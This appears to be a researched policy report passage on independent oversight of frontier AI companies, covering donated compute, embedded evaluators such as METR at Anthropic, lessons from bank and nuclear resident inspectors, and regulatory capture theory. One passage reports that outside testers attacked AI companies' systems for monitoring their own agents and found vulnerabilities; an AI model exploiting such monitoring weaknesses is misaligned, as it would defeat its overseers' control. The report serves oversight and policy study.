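Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing. Its operating costs were about $17.6 billion, or roughly $190 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic would take a little over six hours to spend what Nvidia and Microsoft gave the NAIRR pilot, and less than two weeks to spend what the 11 partners promised Genesis in October.

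These costs include salaries and all other expenses, so they overstate what Anthropic spends on computing. The gap is still unlikely to close, because the filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The Genesis figures may also be inflated, because companies can value credits at the price a customer would pay, which is normally more than the computing costs them to provide.

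Outside researchers need enough computing power to repeat the most important experiments. They do not need to match a company's whole budget, since much of its computing goes to serving customers. If a safety method fails on a series of increasingly large models, for instance, the company would have to explain why it should work on an even larger one. But such a series could cost many times the $62,500 that an average NAIRR project would get from the two largest known gifts.

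### Donors as research subjects

Many of the donors make the models that outside researchers most need to study. Suppose a university team uses a company's credits to show that the company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The company could decline to renew the credits the next year without giving a reason. Even if the company would have renewed them, a team that depends on the credits may choose a safer topic, and nobody outside the team would know.

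Gifts can also run out even when the donor means well. Nvidia's pledge to the pilot covered two years. According to Granted AI, the call for proposals warned that some resources might become unavailable once researchers had used up the available contributions. Training a model or tracking its behaviour over several versions can take longer than a gift lasts.

Without the companies' donations, NAIRR would probably have been smaller and had fewer of the latest chips, but it would still have existed, because its pilot also relied on machines that taxpayers had paid for. The usual argument that little would exist without the donations is largely true of access to closed models, which only their makers can give, but less true of computing. Katie Antypas, an NSF official, has called the contributions of companies and other agencies "critical", according to NSF.

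The risk also depends on the donor. Nvidia and AMD account for more than 60% of the $2.4 billion promised to Genesis. A chipmaker has little reason to object to a study that criticises a chatbot, though it might object to research that supports tighter controls on chip exports. OpenAI has a much more direct interest in what researchers learn about its models.

Donations do less harm if the donor cannot influence who gets them. NAIRR's common portal helps limit that influence. NSF could also ask companies to commit credits several years in advance, without a right to cancel. It could use public computers for any project that studies a donor's own models. Public money is most valuable for these projects, since researchers can find other sponsors for work on crops or fusion.

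Dependence on gifts from AI companies may affect officials more than researchers. OpenAI's $200 million pledge to Genesis is at least 13 times what CAISI receives in a year. If lawmakers moved CAISI to the Department of Energy, as some have discussed, it would join a department whose flagship programme, Genesis, relies on gifts from the companies CAISI tests.

The department also likes to make deals quickly. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said of the Genesis partnerships that "we don't go through a long process", according to GovCIO (2026). Speed is useful because chips go out of date in a few years, but a longer process gives competitors and the public a chance to see the terms and object. Gil was IBM's research director when IBM joined the NAIRR pilot, and IBM has since joined Genesis. His background is a good reason to publish the agreements, although it is not evidence of favouritism and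 few people without it could run such a programme.

### A public partnership that trains its own models

Belfield proposes a much more ambitious arrangement, in which a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading AI companies would train frontier models. Governments would share the cost of the computers and control how the partnership used them. Governments would also see each model throughout development, so they would not have to ask a company for access shortly before release.

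People often compare this idea to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where countries share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter jet is a better comparison, because frontier AI has military uses and the partners would not share it with rivals. Allied countries helped pay for the jet, and those that paid more got more of the technology and earlier access to the aircraft. But the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending.

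Belfield ranks the partnership against private companies and a purely national project on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and the feasibility ranking may outweigh the others. Belfield expected a frontier computing cluster in 2030 to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than governments have committed to Genesis. Allies would also have to trust each other with the models, and in September 2026 the White House was trying to delay Britain's access even for testing.

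The partnership would still need independent oversight. A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a model would be as reluctant as any company to hear that the model was unsafe. Someone outside the project would have to test it, on computers that the project did not control.

### Who controls the computers

Agencies control the machines they own, and companies control their credits and closed models. In Genesis, the Department of Energy also vets everyone who wants to use the platform. Vetting is reasonable for a system that holds sensitive data, but it could let officials keep out critics of the government or its partners. Publishing the grounds for refusal and allowing appeals would make that harder.

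Taxpayers fund the British resource, while NAIRR and Genesis combine public money with gifts. NAIRR researchers are mostly in universities and would normally publish their findings. Genesis research is likely to be kept more secret, because the order calls for rules on trade secrets, ownership of inventions and classified data. The energy secretary must report to the president every year on the results of the partnerships, but the order does not require anyone to publish the report.

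No law requires companies to contribute to NAIRR or Genesis. If a company contributed nothing, researchers could still study open models on public computers. They would need the company's permission to study its closed models, no matter how many chips they had, unless a law gave them a right of access like the European Commission's.

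## Government inspectors stationed inside companies

Even researchers with plenty of computing power cannot see what happens inside an AI company, such as whether staff skip a safety check to meet a deadline, but someone working in the building might. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law that would put outside evaluators inside every frontier AI company. This is one of five principles for legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

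### What the evaluators would do

Amodei had defined the evaluators' role two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A team from an outside organisation would have ongoing, "employee-like" access. It would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and promises, report incidents, and help assess whether models behave as intended. The team would examine the training process as well as finished models, which would give it a much earlier view than AISI or CAISI usually gets.

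Amodei proposes placing third-party assessors, not government inspectors, inside AI companies, although he cites as a precedent the supervisors that bank regulators station inside banks. His definition does not specify who would receive the assessors' reports. The new essay calls for companies to share sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators", according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A law with that wording could let companies share the information only with independent evaluators.

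Under the other four principles, a company would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test every frontier model for biological, cyber and other dangers. The government could block a model's release or stop its training or internal use. Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That phrase fairly describes how his company lost two models in June.

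The last two principles concern speed. Amodei wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps by making companies wait before they use a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days. He also wants the law to moderate how fast AI advances across the industry. In most cases, states could pass stricter rules, and a company that followed the law could still be sued for harm, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

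### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic has begun a voluntary version of the plan. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also work as evaluators. The METR team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

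Shorter visits had already found problems. In March, a METR employee finished three weeks of attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Two testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results, according to METR's *Updates*. Testers could hardly have found these flaws through a public interface, since customers don't interact with the monitoring systems.

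It is less clear how much the evaluators can tell anyone else. In September, Amodei promised them the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

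METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redactions. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's reading, which no second expert can check.

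### Examiners at the New York Fed

American bank regulators have kept staff inside the largest banks for decades. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of them, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its examiners had not done more before the 2008 financial crisis. The examiners worked in the banks, had access to confidential records and met regularly with executives.

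Beim's 2009 report, based on interviews, described examiners who deferred to the banks, so they looked less hard for problems and did not follow up forcefully on the ones they found. One employee told him that regulatory capture was visible within three weeks on the job. Beim also described problems at the regulator's own headquarters, where staff were afraid to contradict their superiors and decisions needed so much consensus that warnings grew weaker as they moved up the hierarchy.

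Beim's interviews are imperfect evidence because people reinterpret events after a disaster, and he had no comparison group of banks without examiners on site. Still, his interviewees had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed their own employer.

Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if some of them might be disruptive. Carmen Segarra, one of the specialists hired afterwards, joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked on Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and said that her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. It denied that her finding was the reason, and a court threw out her lawsuit. Whoever was right, the dispute shows that inspectors need to report to people who are both outside the bank and willing to act on what they report.

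### Two supervisors for the same bank

It is hard to measure whether an inspector is too lenient. If banks under one regulator get better ratings than banks under another, the first regulator may be more lenient, or its banks may be safer. American banks can also choose between a state and a federal charter, so a weak bank might pick the more lenient regulator.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, avoids this problem. Many state-chartered banks have a state and a federal supervisor, who take turns examining the bank on a fixed schedule, every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate banks on the same scale, from 1 for the soundest to 5 for the weakest.

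Suppose state officials rate a bank 2 one year, federal officials rate it 3 the next, and state officials then return it to 2. One such sequence proves little, because the bank may have had a bad year when the federal officials examined it. But the schedule is set in advance, so federal officials are no more likely than state officials to arrive in a bad year, and good and bad years should even out between them over thousands of examinations. The researchers also compared each bank with itself, which rules out differences between banks, so any consistent gap in ratings must come from the supervisors.

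Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and the states partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. Banks reported worse loans and held more capital when the federal team was in charge, so the supervisor affected the banks' behaviour as well as their grades. More banks failed in states where supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones.

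The study found no support for the usual suspicion that lenient officials hope for jobs at the banks. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, so some may go easy on a bank to protect jobs in the state rather than for personal gain. Differences in resources also explained part of the gap.

The study offers only limited support for rotating individual inspectors, because it examined alternating agencies and did not measure whether one examiner becomes softer after years at the same bank. Rotating individuals is still a sensible precaution against friendships like those Beim's interviewees described. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, repeated its concern that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, does not require case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC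 should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*).

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, found that supervisors had noticed several of the bank's problems but had not fully appreciated how vulnerable it was. When the bank failed, it had 31 open warnings about its safety and soundness, about three times as many as similar banks.

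Supervisors use this kind of warning to tell a bank to fix something. If the bank delays, they can downgrade it, restrict its growth or issue a formal order. At Silicon Valley Bank, they escalated too slowly. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, but supervisors were still judging it partly as a smaller bank. Barr's review also reported that a policy of reducing the burden on banks had made staff feel they needed more evidence before acting.

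Regulators may since have made this harder. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked them to drop recent policies that raise the bar for criticising a bank and for escalating the criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She argued that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reported that risk managers also worry that American regulators are replacing supervisors with banks' internal auditors. Internal auditors know the bank well but work for it.

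### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. They walk through the plant, watch the control room, observe maintenance and read the reports that workers file when something breaks. If there is an accident, they are the first government officials on the scene.

Federal rules specify the access that Amodei describes only roughly. A plant must give resident inspectors office space and the same immediate access that its regular employees have, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. It may not warn its staff that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks it to.

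Resident inspectors normally stay at one site for at most seven years. They may not own shares in the companies that run nuclear plants, and the NRC expects them to limit social contact with plant staff, which takes effort in a small town where the plant is the main employer. They report to a regional office, whose managers visit the sites partly to check that the inspectors are still objective. Plant owners pay fees that cover most of the NRC's budget, but Congress sets that budget and the agency pays the inspectors, so a plant manager who dislikes a finding cannot cut the inspector's salary.

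Even with these protections, inspectors missed one of the worst cases of damage at an American reactor. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a cavity about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Less than half an inch of stainless-steel lining was holding back the water, and it was not designed for that. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly.

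The corrosion had probably gone on for years. Rust had clogged filters in the reactor building far more often than normal, and a photograph taken during a shutdown in 2000 showed reddish deposits running down the lid. The GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught the problem. The NRC's resident inspectors had known of some of the signs but not recognised what they meant, and the agency had inspected Davis-Besse less closely because it considered the plant well run. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had also given the NRC false information, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

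The NRC came close to finding the hole earlier. In late 2001, its staff were worried about cracks at similar reactors and drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later found that the NRC had made this decision largely to limit the company's financial losses.

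### What presence needs to work

Inspectors in both industries had excellent access, and several of the worst failures came after someone had noticed a problem. Authority to escalate therefore looks like the most important condition. Supervisors could have restricted Silicon Valley Bank, and the NRC could have closed Davis-Besse in December, but each regulator gave the company more time. A law can reduce the temptation to delay by setting deadlines. For example, a warning still unresolved after 60 days could go automatically to more senior officials, who would have to act or explain in writing why they had not.

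A separate chain of command also helps if the people inspectors report to want to hear bad news. The New York Fed's examiners had a separate chain of command and still kept quiet. The most important thing about inspectors' pay is who pays them. The evidence that inspectors go easy on companies in the hope of a better job is weaker than one might expect, but a rule against moving straight from inspecting a company to working for it has few drawbacks.

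The case for rotating inspectors is based more on common sense than on data. A new inspector at Davis-Besse might have asked why the filters kept filling with rust, when people who had watched it happen gradually had stopped asking. But a new inspector could also have missed the signs because they knew less about what was normal at the plant.

Nobody knows how many accidents resident inspectors have prevented. When an inspector points out a faulty valve and workers fix it, the repair never makes the news, so the public record overrepresents inspectors' failures.

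### How AI companies differ from banks and reactors

Agarwal and colleagues had enough examinations for a statistical comparison because their data covered thousands of banks. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, too few to reliably measure whether one evaluator is more lenient than another. Alternating teams would still be useful. If METR assessed a company in spring and a government team assessed it in autumn using the same criteria, a large disagreement would give officials a reason to look more closely.

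A reactor also changes little from one year to the next, whereas an AI company may replace its best model within months. Seven years is far too long for an AI posting, since ChatGPT did not exist seven years ago. An evaluator may need a few months to learn how a company works, so one or two years seems more reasonable, with postings overlapping so that newcomers can learn from experienced evaluators. Evaluators could also fall behind, as supervisors did at Silicon Valley Bank, which was changing much more slowly than Anthropic is.

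Few people have the skills for this work. METR has about 35 employees, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Putting six people in each of the six companies that signed the September accord would take 36, roughly its entire staff. Access alone would not make up for the shortage. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes.

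Rotating inspectors among so few AI companies also risks spreading trade secrets. An evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI may know how Anthropic trains its next model, whereas a nuclear inspector who moves from Ohio to Texas carries few valuable secrets. Longer gaps between postings would help, as would sending people to a government institute before they go to a competitor, but both would take scarce experts away from inspections.

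Spies and criminals would also have a reason to attack the evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security. When evaluators work on the company's own equipment, as they do at Anthropic, thieves could take less from METR, but the company could monitor the evaluators' work.

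### Who would control the evaluators

Anthropic currently chooses its evaluators and can withdraw their access. This is one of Gyges's objections to comparing METR with a bank regulator. He also cites METR's small staff and some employees' strong social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself has disclosed. He even suspects an attempt to evade real oversight. The voluntary arrangement does lack a regulator's authority, but Amodei's proposed law would make access compulsory and could borrow the wording of the nuclear rules. The law should also let an agency choose the evaluators, so that companies cannot pick lenient ones.

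METR doesn't take cash from AI companies for its evaluations, according to Gyges. It does accept free use of their models, as METR states on its website, and large-scale use is worth a lot of money. Donors promised METR about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably keep operating after a dispute with one company. Gyges objects that some of METR's recent funding traces back to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. A fee on all frontier companies, collected and spent by an agency as in the nuclear industry, would satisfy those criteria better than donations do.

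Anthropic has the final say over which confidential details are published. But its reason for keeping evidence from competitors does not apply to a regulator bound by confidentiality. If evaluators had to send their complete findings to an agency, someone outside Anthropic and METR could check whether the redactions were justified.

That agency would also need to be able to act. Suppose an evaluator learns on Monday that a company plans to give an untested model control of its internal systems on Friday. Under the voluntary arrangement, the evaluator can object and later publish, perhaps with the details removed. Under the full plan, the government could block the internal use, but only if an official with that power heard about it before Friday. The law should therefore let evaluators report directly to the officials who can stop a deployment, and protect them from losing their posts for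 doing so.

A company that refuses to admit evaluators today faces no legal penalty. Amodei himself thinks voluntary commitments are inadequate, because the public is at risk if even one company defects. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

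## Regulatory capture: how it works, how to detect it and what limits it

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, has called Amodei's plan for frontier AI law "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He thinks strict rules would protect the biggest companies from competitors. Many AI policy experts instead fear that companies will use their influence to keep the rules weak. Both fears draw on an economic theory from 1971.

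### Stigler's theory

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. Companies want it because the state can keep competitors out, whereas a cash subsidy would attract new firms that want a share. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

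Stigler also studied state limits on truck weight in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where trucks threatened the railways less because rail journeys were long. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits Stigler's theory, but states with short rail journeys may have had other reasons to keep heavy trucks off the road.

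Small groups can win such contests because the losers hardly notice. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per person. Few voters would study oil policy to save $25, but the oil companies had a fortune at stake. AI is similar, since a handful of companies have a lot to gain or lose from rules that most voters will never read.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. He called his results on occupational licensing "not robust". He also never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

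### A stricter test

Stigler told economists to deduce a law's "truly intended effects" from its "actual effects." Carpenter and Moss object that this makes capture too easy to find. Nearly every rule benefits someone, so a researcher who looks for a winner will find one.

In an 1892 letter, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a client not to seek the abolition of the federal railway commission, because he expected it to adopt the railways' view as it got older. The letter records only the prediction of one lawyer with a stake in the matter, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture.

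Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that a critic could prove it wrong
- that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
- that the industry meant this to happen, acted to bring it about, and plausibly caused a good part of the change

People disagree about the public interest, so Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could measure it by the laws that Congress has passed.

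Suppose an agency cuts its testing period for new models from 30 days to 10. If the law requires the agency to find dangerous abilities before release, critics can judge the cut against that requirement. To show capture, they would need evidence that testers now miss dangers they used to find, and perhaps emails in which a company pressed for the shorter period knowing this would happen. If better software finds the same dangers in 10 days, policy has not moved away from the public interest. If the agency shortened the tests because it had lost half its staff, the public is worse off, but the company did not cause it.

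A company's access to officials and their agreement with it don't by themselves prove capture, because the company may usually be right. Reiss (2012) argues that people should stop calling agencies names and instead find out when a close relationship with industry serves the public.

Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that the test will miss some real cases, because companies seldom write down that they want to harm the public. They think false accusations of capture are more common than missed cases. They doubt that anyone has fully proved the industry's role even in the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider perhaps the best-documented American example. Secrecy, such as that around the terms of CAISI's agreements, makes the test even harder to apply to AI.

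Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry has made regulation worse, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better if the government abolished the rules or replaced the agency. A testing centre that softens some of its findings to please companies may still be worth keeping if it gets dangerous flaws fixed.

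### Why cooperation can last without trust

Regulators have good reasons to work closely with companies. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, describes a Californian manufacturer that persuaded its local air pollution agency to accept a thicker oil in place of the scrubber that the law required. Scholz estimated that this cost the firm about $2 million a year and cut pollution by 100 tons. A firm in another district fought the agency over a similar rule, and it probably spent more than $3 million a year to cut pollution by 75 tons at best.

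Each side in the friendly district could have cheated the other. The firm might have exaggerated what the oil would do, and the agency might have accepted the cleaner process and then demanded the scrubber as well. Scholz analysed this problem as a game the two sides play repeatedly. The points below are a simplified version of that analysis.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
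| **Firm complies** | Firm 3, regulator 3 | Firm 0, regulator 5 |
| **Firm evades** | Firm 5, regulator 0 | Firm 1, regulator 1 |

If the firm and the regulator play only once, the firm does better by evading, whether the regulator is flexible (5 instead of 3) or strict (1 instead of 0). The regulator likewise does better by being strict, whatever the firm does. Both therefore get 1, although each would have got 3 if the firm had complied and the regulator had been flexible.

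This changes when the firm and the regulator interact repeatedly. Suppose the regulator is flexible until the firm first evades, and strict forever after. The firm gives the next round a weight of *w*, so a point in that round is worth *w* points now.

- If the firm always complies, it gets 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *w*).
- If it evades, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which equals 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

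Complying is at least as good as evading when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, which means *w* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A firm that weights the future at *w* = 0.8 gets 15 points by complying and 9 by evading. At *w* = 0.3, it gets about 4.3 by complying and 5.4 by evading, so it evades.

Permanent retaliation is a poor policy in practice, because one mistaken accusation would end cooperation for good. Scholz recommends "tit for tat", in which the regulator starts flexible and then copies what the firm did in the previous round. But a forgiving regulator is easier to exploit, because the firm can alternate between evading and complying, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. *w* has to be at least 2/3 to make that unprofitable.

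The weight *w* depends on how much the firm values later gains and how likely it thinks another round is. For a frontier company, a round might be the release of a new model. If the company discounts the next release by 10% and sees a 60% chance that the testing programme will still exist by then, *w* is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. That is just enough to sustain cooperation under permanent retaliation, but too little under tit for tat. A government that keeps replacing its testing centre's directors, as the White House did at CAISI, gives companies less reason to cooperate with it now.

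Scholz's model also assumes that the regulator finds out after each round what the firm did, but an AI company might hide a bad test result for years. If the company values each round at 0.8 times the one before, permanent retaliation deters it only when officials catch at least one evasion in four. At 0.6, they must catch at least two in three. Better access to models therefore makes cooperation more stable, even if officials never use what they learn to punish anyone.

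### How the same relationship allows capture

Ayres and Braithwaite noticed that the conditions that encourage cooperation in this game also encourage capture. In the study of 96 Australian agencies, agencies were less inclined to prosecute if they oversaw few firms in a single industry, if the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and if many inspectors had worked in the industry. The game predicts this pattern because people cooperate when they expect to meet again, but capture would produce the same pattern. AI testing has most of the features associated with less prosecution in the study.

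Ayres and Braithwaite added capture to the game by letting the firm win the regulator's sympathy, through anything from friendship to bribery. A sympathetic regulator puts some weight on the firm's points as well as its own. With the points above, the two choices are equal for the official at a weight of 20%. If the firm evades, being strict is worth 1, and staying flexible is worth 80% of the regulator's 0 plus 20% of the firm's 5, which is also 1. Above 20%, the official prefers to stay flexible even when the firm evades, so the firm has no reason to comply.

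Some sympathy for firms is useful because it stops officials from bullying those that cooperate. But with these points, an official stops bullying only when the firm's interests get a weight of 40%, and stops punishing cheats at a much lower weight. Other points could reverse that order. Ayres and Braithwaite hope that training can produce officials who would be ashamed to bully cooperative firms or let cheats go unpunished.

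Discretion also has both benefits and risks. The Californian agency could accept the thicker oil only because it was free to depart from the rule, but an official with that freedom can also accept a substitute that does not work. Strict rules would prevent both. Agencies often rotate their inspectors to prevent capture, but this also weakens cooperation, because a firm gains less from treating an inspector well if it will not see that inspector again.

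### A third party with the power to act

Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is to give a public-interest group the right to see everything the regulator sees, take part in the negotiations, and take the firm to court if the regulator will not. Most Australian states had moved towards this for workplace safety. A union's safety representative could go round the factory with the inspector, sit in on the meetings, receive the report, and pursue the case if the inspector dropped it.

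Capture costs more when a firm has to win over a public-interest group as well as the agency. A firm gains 2 points more per round by evading a flexible regulator than by cooperating. If winning over the agency costs 1.5 points a round, capture is worthwhile. If winning over the group costs another 1.5, the total is 3 and capture is no longer worthwhile. Some people cannot be won over at any price. Ayres and Braithwaite ask what company would be foolish enough to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner.

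The group can act out of self-interest. They suggest, for instance, that flour millers could challenge a cosy arrangement that keeps wheat prices high. In AI, hospitals and banks could challenge a similar arrangement over tests of hacking ability, since they would suffer if a dangerous model passed.

Full information is harder to arrange in AI than in a factory, because the group would need people with security clearances and would have to protect companies' trade secrets. A small panel of cleared experts could meet both requirements, but they could not tell the hospitals or banks they represent much of what they had seen.

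That matters because companies may capture the group too. Its leaders might take a company's money, or care more about a political career than about the members. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition to prevent this, because other groups want the group's place in the negotiations and members can vote out leaders who make bad deals. Members cannot vote leaders out for bad deals if the deals are secret.

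A group may also be too aggressive, because a public fight can bring in more donations than a quiet agreement. In a later study of 34 states, Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints, and poor enforcement may have caused more complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite expect groups to become more reasonable once they have real power, which is plausible but unproved.

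*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* criticises Ayres and Braithwaite for not taking the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. This criticism is fair in AI. METR's indirect financial tie to investors in Anthropic, for example, came about without anyone offering a bribe.

### The evidence on AI policy

The most direct study is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande, who interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, to weak regulation, or to rules that favour some goals too much over others. Agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, the industry's influence on academic research in 10, and its control of information in 9. The high status of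 people in the industry and the industry's influence on the media each came up in 7.

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stronger transparency and ethics rules, and better access to policymaking for outside groups. These proposals fit the channels of influence that the 17 experts they interviewed described. But the interviews record what those experts believed before the Trump administration changed American AI policy, and they do not identify a rule that companies shaped in their favor.

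Staff movement between governments and AI companies raises suspicions on all sides. Sacks has criticised Anthropic for hiring the "Biden AI team", according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026). Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*, published when Sacks was the president's AI czar, pointed out that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. CAISI and AISI both recruit from the companies they test. These ties create opportunities for influence, but an opportunity alone does not meet any of the three parts of Carpenter and Moss's test.

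Financial conflicts of interest may be a bigger problem for private evaluators than for government ones. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many private evaluators are small enough to become dependent on one company's contracts. Some evaluators' staff may also still own shares in an AI company they used to work for. Research on financial auditors has found that such incentives bias their findings in management's favour, but there is no comparable study of AI evaluators.

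The drafting of the EU code comes closest to meeting the test for regulatory capture, but the drafts do not show that the companies' requests caused the changes or that the changes harmed the public.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

Sacks first accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He argues that the company frightens the government into passing rules that only large companies can easily follow. In August 2026 he warned that a "DMV for AI", named after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, would leave models waiting for approval while China carried on without such limits.

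According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he would prefer to let the courts discipline companies through product liability. Liability doesn't require an approval office that someone could capture. But it works only after someone has been harmed, and a lawsuit would be little use after a disaster if the damage exceeded what the company could pay.

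Even rules that do some good can shut out small firms. The economist Sam Peltzman gives two examples in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe far more easily than small ones, and many small American banks disappeared after the financial reforms of 2010 raised their costs. If an AI law cost every company $5 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.01% of its current annualized revenue, while a start-up with sales of $20 million would pay 25%.

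Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller rivals. Kahn (2026) writes in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn agrees with Amodei that regulation and competition can coexist, and points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they have to follow plenty of rules.

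How well an exemption works depends on its threshold. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post, which conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". His concern about the threshold is reasonable. If training at that level cost $50 million today and the price halved every two years, it would cost about $6 million in six years, and many start-ups could afford it. Lawmakers could solve this by exempting companies with low revenue or by raising the threshold regularly.

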